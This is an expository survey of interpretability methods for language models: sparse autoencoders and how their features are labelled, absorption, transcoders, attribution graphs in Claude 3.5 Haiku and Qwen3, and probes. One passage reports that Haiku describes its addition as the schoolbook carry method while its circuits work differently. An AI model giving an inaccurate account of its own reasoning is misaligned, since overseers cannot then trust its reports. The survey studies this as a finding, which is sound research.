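Suppose five features have values of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5 before this step. ReLU keeps the first four. TopK with K = 2 keeps 2.0 and 0.9. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.25 keeps 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3. On a different token, TopK would again keep two features, while JumpReLU might keep one or ten. Letting the number vary seems more natural, since some tokens presumably involve more concepts than others.

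JumpReLU is harder to train because moving a threshold slightly usually changes neither the number of active features nor their strengths. The ordinary gradient therefore doesn't show which way to move the threshold, so researchers replace it with a smoothed estimate. Lieberum and colleagues still chose JumpReLU because earlier tests had found that it gave a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error.

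All three designs can produce dead features, which never activate on any text and which the ordinary training signal cannot revive. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset such features to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) instead describes adding an auxiliary term to the loss, which left almost all of its SAEs with a negligible number of dead features.

### How features get their labels

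The features in a trained SAE have numbers but no descriptions. A person can describe a few dozen of them by reading the texts on which each is most active. When there are millions, researchers use another language model to do this.

Cunningham and colleagues followed a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

1. Record the feature's strength on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescale the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
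2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest strengths and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the feature's strength on each token of ten new fragments, five on which the feature is highly active and five chosen at random.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means that the explanation has no predictive value.

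The scores were far from perfect. Among the explanations for the first five features of one dictionary, the best was "the number '5'" with some names and nouns, which scored 0.57. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. An explanation about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, which is worse than an uninformative explanation would score.

If a test uses only a neuron's strongest examples, a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can look as if it responds to one, because those examples may happen to be alike. Bricken and colleagues therefore drew examples from the whole range of activation strengths. To test whether explanations also predicted effects, they gave Claude the explanation of a feature or neuron and asked whether it would make a particular next token more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for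 neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used a simpler test. A model reads the explanation and a shuffled list of texts, then predicts which texts activate the feature. This is cheaper than predicting a strength for every token, which Bricken and colleagues estimated would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens, at 2023 prices. But the test can be too easy. If a feature responds only to mortgages, the label "finance" will still pass whenever none of the texts that leave the feature inactive are about finance.

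An explanation can also correctly describe when a feature is active but be wrong about how reliable the feature is. Templeton and colleagues distinguish specificity, whether the concept is present when the feature is active, from sensitivity, whether the feature is active when the concept is present. A feature used as a detector needs both. They measured specificity by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 examples for each of four features. They found sensitivity much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept.

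### Early results, 2023 to 2024

Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to 1990s research on sparse coding, which rebuilt images from a few elements of a learned dictionary. Three papers made the method prominent for language models. The models they studied are now old, but their experiments still explain why so many researchers adopted the method.

Cunningham and colleagues used the labelling procedure above to score 150 directions from each of several methods on Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. On the residual stream of the smaller model, SAE features had higher average scores than principal components, random directions and the individual numbers in the activation. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose readings are as far from bell-shaped as possible, was the best of the alternatives. The SAE's advantage was large in the early layers, but its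 features scored about the same as ICA's by layer 4, and its advantage had almost disappeared in the final layer.

They suggest that automated labelling may be partly responsible, since features in late layers are often easier to explain by the words they make more likely than by the words that activate them. ICA was also at a disadvantage because it ran on only about 4 million activations. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that researchers have underestimated ICA because of unoptimised implementations like the one in this comparison.

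A second experiment compared SAE features with principal components as places to intervene. The model had to complete sentences in which Alice gives something to Bob. The researchers replaced the strengths of selected features with those from a sentence about Vanessa, then measured how closely the model's predictions matched its predictions for the Vanessa sentence. Replacing a few SAE features produced a closer match than replacing the same number of principal components. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity caused it.

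Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest language model that has an MLP layer. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its neuron activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. One team member rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale that rewarded a confident, specific and consistent explanation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even suggest what it responded to. The median feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. A single rater from the research team is weak evidence, but the gap is large and the automated scores showed the same pattern.

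One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. Fixing the feature at its highest observed value made the model write Arabic script after a list of numbers. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity most closely matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed the Arabic feature.

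Templeton and colleagues then tested the method on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some of the features were abstract. One for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to mistakes in computer code, including a misspelt variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not to misspellings in English prose. When the researchers fixed this feature at a high value, the model produced an error message for code that had no error.

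In the best-known demonstration, researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times the highest value seen in the data, and Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature had been inactive on the original prompt, and the researchers had interpreted it only from the texts that activated it, so this is good evidence that the interpretation also fits the feature's effect on the output. The result doesn't show that the feature steers better than a difference in means would.

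The paper mostly describes features that the researchers selected, and the dictionaries had large gaps. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it occurred in the data. By the paper's estimate, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. About 65 per cent of the largest dictionary's 34 million features were dead, which left roughly 12 million working ones.

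Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that training minimises a mixture of reconstruction error and sparsity, whereas they wanted interpretability, which they could not measure directly. A different sparsity penalty improved their usual measures but made the features harder to interpret, for reasons they could not explain. They also suspected that the model spreads some features over several layers, in which case an SAE on one layer captures only part of them. They thought it likely that Sonnet has orders of magnitude more features than they found. Finding them all with existing methods would take more computation than training Sonnet.

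### Splitting and absorption

Splitting happens when one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in their dictionary of 512 features and three in their dictionary of 4,096. One of the three responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, which the researchers discovered only by decoding its examples. In the dictionaries trained on Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

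Splitting can be useful. It revealed a distinction between kinds of base64 that nobody had thought to look for, and a small dictionary can serve as a summary of a large one. But it also makes the number of features for a concept depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Someone who wants "the" San Francisco feature has to decide whether to use one feature or eleven. Similarly, when Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, reconstruction error rose smoothly as features became sparser, with no natural stopping point, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct dictionary.

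Absorption is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on a feature's label. It happens when a general feature stays off in some cases where it should be on, because a more specific feature's direction already includes the general one. Suppose a model represents "finance" by adding (1, 0) and "mortgages" by adding (0, 1), and every text about mortgages is also about finance. A mortgage text then has the activation (1, 1). A faithful dictionary rebuilds it with both features at strength 1, a total of 2. Another dictionary has a mortgage feature that points along (0.71, 0.71). At strength 1.41, it rebuilds the activation by itself, so the finance feature can stay off.

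Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, but the alternative has a lower L1 penalty, 1.41λ instead of 2λ. Its penalty is also lower if we count active features, as JumpReLU does, because it uses one instead of two. The training loss is therefore lower with a finance feature that responds to shares, bonds and bank accounts but never to mortgages. A person reading the texts that most activate this feature would label it "finance" and have no reason to suspect that it excludes mortgages.

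Bricken and colleagues reported a pattern that looks similar. In a random sample, their Arabic feature did not activate on five instances of the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic feature was active on all five.

The same incentive can produce features for combinations of unrelated concepts. In the three-concept example, a text containing the first two concepts has the activation (0.5, 0.87). The two correct features would rebuild it with a total strength of 2, but an additional feature pointing at 60 degrees would need a strength of only 1. If that pair of concepts occurs often enough, training favors adding a feature for it, even though the model represents the two concepts separately. McDougall and colleagues note that this happens in small artificial models and say that the extent to which it happens in real ones is an open question.

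### What the features leave out

An SAE never rebuilds activations exactly, and the part it misses may matter. Researchers commonly measure this error in two ways. One is the fraction of the activations' variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, which Templeton and colleagues report was at most 35 per cent for their SAEs. The other is how much worse the model predicts text when its activations are replaced with the rebuilt versions.

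The second measure is more informative, because a small error in an important direction can do more damage than a large one elsewhere. Bricken and colleagues found that this replacement did 21 per cent as much damage as removing the MLP layer's contribution when the dictionary had 4,096 features, and 5.5 per cent as much when it had 131,072. When Cunningham and colleagues made the same kind of replacement at one layer of their 70-million-parameter model, its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, rose severely, from 25 to 40.

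Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although the unexplained variance was similar. Their explanation is that every later layer depends on the residual stream, while a single attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of it.

Unexplained variance can also be misleading because some tokens, especially the first in a text, can have enormous activations. If one activation in a thousand is 100 times as long as the rest, it contributes about 91 per cent of the total squared length, so an SAE that rebuilt only that activation would appear to explain most of the variance. *Qwen-Scope* describes removing very large activations from the training data to keep training stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that *Qwen-Scope* does not specify the threshold for removal,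 and that other published SAEs instead leave out particular tokens, such as those marking the start of a text. Error figures from different collections of SAEs are therefore hard to compare.

### What newer designs repair

TopK and JumpReLU largely fix shrinkage, and better training has made dead features rare. Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, are designed to reduce absorption. Their features come in a fixed order, and the SAE reconstructs each activation several times, for instance with the first 1,000 features, then the first 10,000, then all of them. The loss adds up the errors from all these reconstructions.

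In the mortgage example, suppose that the smallest group contains the finance feature but not the mortgage feature. If the finance feature is off for a mortgage text, the smallest group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. If the finance feature is on, the error is 1. Absorption still lowers the L1 penalty by 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the reconstruction error, so it raises the total loss unless λ is large. The loss also favors putting general concepts in the small groups and specific ones in the later features.

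Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced a new collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, says that Matryoshka training helps the SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves certain flaws in the previous collection. The flaws are probably only partly fixed, since McDougall and colleagues still ask in the technical paper whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve splitting and how much even wide dictionaries miss.

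Other changes in that collection address narrower problems. An extra penalty on frequently active features eliminated those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. A few SAEs also had a short second stage of training that penalised changes in the model's predictions as well as errors in the activations. This targets the errors that affect the model's predictions, so the SAE partly reflects how the model uses its activations.

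Every sparse autoencoder design uses sparsity as a proxy for interpretability. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team behind the collection, one of the leading groups in the field, has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though the team still expects these tools to be useful.

### What SAEs cost, and which ones are available

Cunningham and colleagues trained a small SAE in under an hour on a single graphics processor, but covering every layer of a modern model takes far more computation. The original Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, contained more than 400 SAEs in its main release, with over 30 million features in total. Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. In total, they stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes) and used more than a fifth as much computation as GPT-3's training.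 Storing the activations still took fewer resources than running the model again for every new SAE. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters.

A logistic probe needs only a few hundred labelled texts and a few seconds of computing. Training an SAE takes much more computing, but the resulting dictionary serves many purposes, and only one group has to train it. Once the dictionary is public, using it takes fairly little computing. Encoding one activation of 4,096 numbers with 65,536 features takes about 270 million multiplications, around 3 per cent of what a model with 8 billion parameters needs to process the token.

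*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main public collections with a new one of its own, for versions of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions.

| Collection | Models | Activations covered | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, mainly 2B and 9B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | TopK |
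| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 models | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | JumpReLU |

Gemma Scope 2 offers dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features, though the largest are available for only four layers of each model. Google's guide to one part of the collection, *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features, with 30 to 60 active per token. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries have about 32,000 to 128,000 features, with 50 or 100 active. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes a smaller release for two Gemma 2 models and one Gemma 3 model. Its dictionaries have unusually small inner groups, which make the most frequently active features easier to study.

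The choice of model matters as much as the SAE's design. Six of the seven Qwen-Scope models are base models, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants, whereas every SAE in Gemma Scope 2 also has a version fitted to chat responses. All of these models have published weights. Training an SAE requires access to a model's activations, so only the companies that own the leading commercial models can train SAEs on them.

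## What do transcoders and their circuits show that a list of directions does not?

PCA, logistic regression and SAEs describe what a model's activations contain at one layer, but not how the model computed those contents or what later layers do with them. A transcoder imitates a step of the model's computation instead of reconstructing an activation, so researchers can calculate how much each of its features contributes to features in later layers and trace those contributions from the prompt to the output.

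### How a transcoder links features across layers

To approximate an MLP layer's output from its input x, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used the formulas

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

TC(x) = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

and trained the transcoder to minimise

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The symbols mean the same as for an SAE. Only the first term of the loss differs, because it compares the result with the MLP layer's output rather than with x.

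Suppose we have one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and want to know how a feature in the first affects a feature in the second. The effect passes through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs. For example, a neuron might output ReLU(p − q), where p and q are the strengths of two earlier features. Raising p from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1 if q is 0, but does nothing if q is 5. The link between the two SAE features therefore has no fixed strength, and a measurement on one text may not hold for another.

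With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, there are no neurons between one feature and the next. The earlier feature adds its strength times its writing direction to the residual stream, and the later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its own reading direction. Leaving aside attention and the rescaling step,

contribution = f × (d · e′),

where f and d are the strength and writing direction of the earlier feature, and e′ is the reading direction of the later one. The strength f is input-dependent, meaning that it changes with the text. The dot product is input-invariant, because it depends only on the trained weights.

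Suppose a target feature has two sources. The first has an activation of 2, and its writing direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the target's reading direction, so it contributes 0.6 to the target's input. The second has an activation of 1 and a dot product of −0.2, so it contributes −0.2. The total input is 0.4. On another text, the dot products stay the same, but the first source might have an activation of 5 and the second might be inactive, which gives a total of 1.5. The contributions add exactly only up to the target's nonlinear step. If the target has a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, it is off on the first text, and removing the second source would raise its input to 0.6 and turn it on.

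The input-invariant dot products list every earlier feature that could activate a given later feature. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates the later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too. Without running the model on any text, Dunefsky and colleagues also took the dot product of a feature's reading direction with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

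### A circuit in GPT-2

A circuit is a part of a model's computation that produces a particular behaviour. Dunefsky and colleagues look for one by starting from a single feature, computing how much every earlier feature contributes to it, keeping the largest contributors, and repeating the calculation for each of those.

Some contributions come from earlier tokens through attention. Each head in an attention layer gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens in proportion to these weights, which are called the head's attention pattern. If we fix the pattern at its values from the model's actual run, the copying uses only multiplication and addition, so a feature's contribution through a head is as easy to calculate as a direct one.

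To test whether circuits reveal anything researchers don't already expect, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what randomly chosen features do without looking at the texts that activate them. One feature was in the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. On one hidden text, the largest contributions to its activation at the current token came from semicolon features. Those from the preceding tokens came from year and surname features, and one from further back came from an opening-bracket feature. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between citations. When they looked at the texts, those that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

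The test was not completely blind, because first-layer features often respond to a single token and so reveal much of the text. In six other case studies, the researchers therefore did not use information about which first-layer features were active.

They also studied a behaviour that other researchers had already traced to particular layers. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small favours continuations above 37. In the transcoder circuit, features for two-digit numbers affect features in layer 10 through an attention head in layer 9. Each of these layer-10 features responds to years in a certain range and makes later years more likely. When fewer than 24 transcoder features were left on in layer 10, they preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the probability of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance.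 Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer, so the circuit is a simplified account of what the layer does.

### Are transcoder features easier to interpret than SAE features?

Tracing contributions between features is useful only if people can tell what the features mean. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to favour either method.

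In a larger comparison using automated labelling, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) trained SAEs and transcoders on the same MLP layers. It tested how well Llama 3.1 70B could use its own explanation of a feature to pick out the texts that activate it. Half of the texts activated the feature, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On Pythia 160M, with 32 features active per token, accuracy averaged 70 per cent for SAE features and 79 per cent for transcoder features.

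However, replacing the MLP layer with the plain transcoder raised the model's prediction error by 1.23 per cent, compared with 1.10 per cent for the SAE. With 64 active features, the increases were 1.46 and 0.79 per cent. Paulo and colleagues fixed this with a skip transcoder, which multiplies the layer's input by a single matrix and adds the result to the sum of the features. With 32 active features, it raised the error by 0.73 per cent, less than the SAE did, and scored 81 per cent for interpretability. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model they tested, the skip transcoder scored 80 per cent and the SAE 76.

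This is good evidence that transcoder features are somewhat easier to describe than features of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The experiment did not include SAEs trained on the residual stream, so it is only weak evidence about those. Transcoders also don't solve the absorption problem, which Paulo and colleagues found about equally often in transcoders and SAEs. And the skip transcoder's extra matrix computes part of the layer's output without using any features, so understanding the layer also requires working out what that matrix does.

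### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed these calculations into a procedure for drawing an attribution graph of a model's response to one prompt. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. In one example, the research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

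In an ordinary transcoder, a feature writes only to the output of its own MLP layer. Models often strengthen the same information over many consecutive layers, so separate transcoders learn nearly the same feature repeatedly. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate writing direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer 3, for example, is the sum of what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku, with averages of 88 and 235 active per token.

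Cross-layer features make graphs much shorter. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. This may remove steps that the model actually takes. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other over several layers. If that also happens in the model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

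Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's outputs produced a replacement model that predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model in 50 per cent of tests. The tests covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded its easiest predictions and its mistakes. This is a demanding test because small errors in each layer add up, but a 50 per cent match still means that the features alone are not an adequate substitute for the model.

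For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction, which becomes an error node in the graph. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the graph is right, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.

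**Calculate the edges.** With those quantities frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. An edge is the source's strength times a weight, as in the earlier example, where the edges were 0.6 and −0.2. The weight is the sum over every route from source to target, whether directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. The direct route has the same weight on every prompt, but the weight of a route through attention depends on the frozen attention patterns, so it applies only to that prompt.

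A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node to add up to 1. The edges of 0.6 and −0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. If the target supplies 40 per cent of the input to the output token, the first source has an influence of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 through that target. The researchers add up all such paths to get each node's total influence. The usual settings keep the nodes that account for 80 per cent of the influence, and then the edges that account for 98 per cent of what remains. This leaves about one in ten nodes and about one in 500 edges.

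Three features active on the word "Digital" respond to it in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, matters for this prompt. The researchers group such features by hand. They tried to automate this step but found no method that worked well enough. In the simplified graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each strengthen features for the word's first letter, which in turn strengthen features that promote "DAG".

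Finally, the researchers **intervene in the original model**. They change the strength of a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For instance, suppressing the features for "Digital" should weaken those for its first letter and make "DAG" less likely. If the graph has an edge from A to B, suppressing A with attention frozen will almost certainly reduce B, because the same weights determine the edge and the effect. The real test is therefore whether the change in B affects later features and the output.

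### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the procedure to investigate whether Haiku goes through intermediate steps when it answers a question in a single word. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

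In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate features that favour "Austin". The graph also contains a direct route, with positive edges from Dallas to Austin.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also ran the same question about Oakland and recorded which California features were active. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated those California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still said Dallas, the answer must depend at least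 partly on a representation of the state.

A probe trained to identify the state would probably find Texas in these activations as well, but its accuracy would show only that Texas can be decoded, not that the model uses it to reach the answer. Swapping the probe's directions for Texas and California would test the same claim as Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, but a researcher would first have to guess that the state is the intermediate step. With transcoders, the researcher can get that hypothesis from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools such as probes may be enough once there is a hypothesis to test.

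In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used an intervention to check what a successful probe had found. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. They then trained probes with one hidden layer to predict, from the prompt's last token, which animal the model would name. On Llama 3 8B, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

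The researchers then replaced all of that token's activations with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10 per cent of the replacements produced the second prompt's animal, and most left the original animal unchanged. The other tokens may have held the same information, so the experiment does not prove that the last token was irrelevant, but it shows that the information the probe detected there was not enough to determine the animal.

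### Planning a rhyme

In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for the last word led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected Haiku, which writes one token at a time, to look for a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

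They suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit". The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

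The evidence for planning in these poems is strong because the interventions changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the dictionary had no feature for the planned word.

A circuit can also show that a model's description of its own method is wrong. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another works out that it must end in 5, and later features combine the two. When Haiku is asked how it got the answer, its explanation is the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although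 two numbers ending in 6 should give 92. The experiments support two paths but not every detail of the researchers' explanation.

### Does the same planning appear in open models?

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using an ordinary transcoder for each MLP layer. They count a model as planning only when forward and backward planning occur together. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for that word.

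The simplest task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model has to work out the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". In the 14B model's graphs, features for "accountant" activated features that favour "an".

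Switching off the planning features made "an" less likely where models had been right. Multiplying their strength by five made "an" much more likely where models had been wrong, including in the 4B and 8B models. Strengthening randomly chosen features did not help. Freezing all other features made the effects much weaker, so the planning features must work partly through the intermediate features in the graph.

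The Qwen3 models gave a different result from Haiku on rhyming couplets. The larger ones had features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. Replacing these with features for another rhyme produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while the 14B model ordinarily rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. But the words before the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Qwen3 therefore showed forward planning in couplets but little sign of backward planning. In a few cases, features for an upcoming word did make the larger models prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

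Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves with scale. Their results fit that conclusion within the Qwen3 family, but the difference between Qwen3 and Haiku could have other explanations, since the two studies used different kinds of transcoder and differently trained models. Hanna and Ameisen also report that the circuits for multi-step factual questions in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, so some circuits do seem to carry over between models.

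### What attribution graphs leave out

The largest gap is attention. A graph treats attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to features for the token "B" in the list of options but did not show how the model had picked that option. Graphs are probably least useful for questions like this, because much of what attention does is select among information already in the prompt. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, lists later work on attention and on a new kind of transcoder built from a sparse mixture of linear transforms.

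Error nodes cause a second kind of failure. They have no description and no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. When Haiku refused a request for malicious code written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them.

Graphs also normally contain only active features, although an inactive feature can matter just as much. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features would otherwise have been active. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin". They knew to make this comparison because they already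 suspected that familiarity mattered.

Feature splitting makes it hard to generalise from one graph to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism with different features, and someone comparing them may not notice.

The input-invariant weights are hard to use in large dictionaries, although they seemed to offer a way to avoid studying prompts one at a time. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, many pairs have a large dot product by chance. Many of the strongest positive links in the 18-layer model joined features that were never active together in a sample of 150 million tokens. Weighting each link by how strongly its two features are active together removes many of these accidental links, but it also removes real ones in which one feature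 always keeps another inactive. The weights were much easier to interpret when the researchers considered only features active on addition problems.

### How faithful are the circuits, and what do they cost?

A graph is faithful if the original model uses the mechanism it describes. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. In a stricter test, they disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. The changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the similarity fell with each further layer, so short chains of cause and effect are more trustworthy than long ones.

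The successful interventions are also less precise than they may seem. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layer range with the strongest effect. Setting a group to zero often changed the output too little, so they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original strength. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The examples are therefore good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but not that those mechanisms are typical. The estimate is a subjective judgement by the people who developed the method.

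Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing time but has to be done only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B with 5 million features. Once suitable transcoders existed, Hanna and Ameisen could compute a graph for each Qwen3 prompt in between a few seconds and about two minutes.

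Understanding the graph takes longer. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture after one or two hours, though interventions take more time. Anthropic estimated a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. At an hour and a half each, 100 prompts would take one person about four weeks, and about 25 would yield a satisfying explanation if the success rate held.

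Free software has made the method available outside Anthropic. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for finding circuits, which people can also use through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The main obstacle for outside researchers is now that few transcoders exist for large open models. Hanna and Ameisen's study, which they describe as the largest of its kind on open models, covered models of up to 14 billion parameters.

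## Which method best detects a concept that can be named in advance?

If someone can name a concept and label examples of it, a linear probe on the model's raw activations is usually the best detector or close to it. Probes on SAE features have done slightly worse in the broadest comparisons, even on test data unlike the training data, where researchers expected them to do better. SAE probes have done better mainly when the evidence for a concept is scattered through a text, and some of those advantages shrink when the raw-activation probe can also use every token.

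### How to build a probe from SAE features

An SAE probe is a logistic regression whose inputs are feature strengths instead of raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, build one in three steps:

1. Run the labelled texts through the model and the SAE, and record the strength of every feature.
2. Average each feature's strength over the texts with the concept and over those without it. Keep the k features with the largest absolute difference between the two averages.
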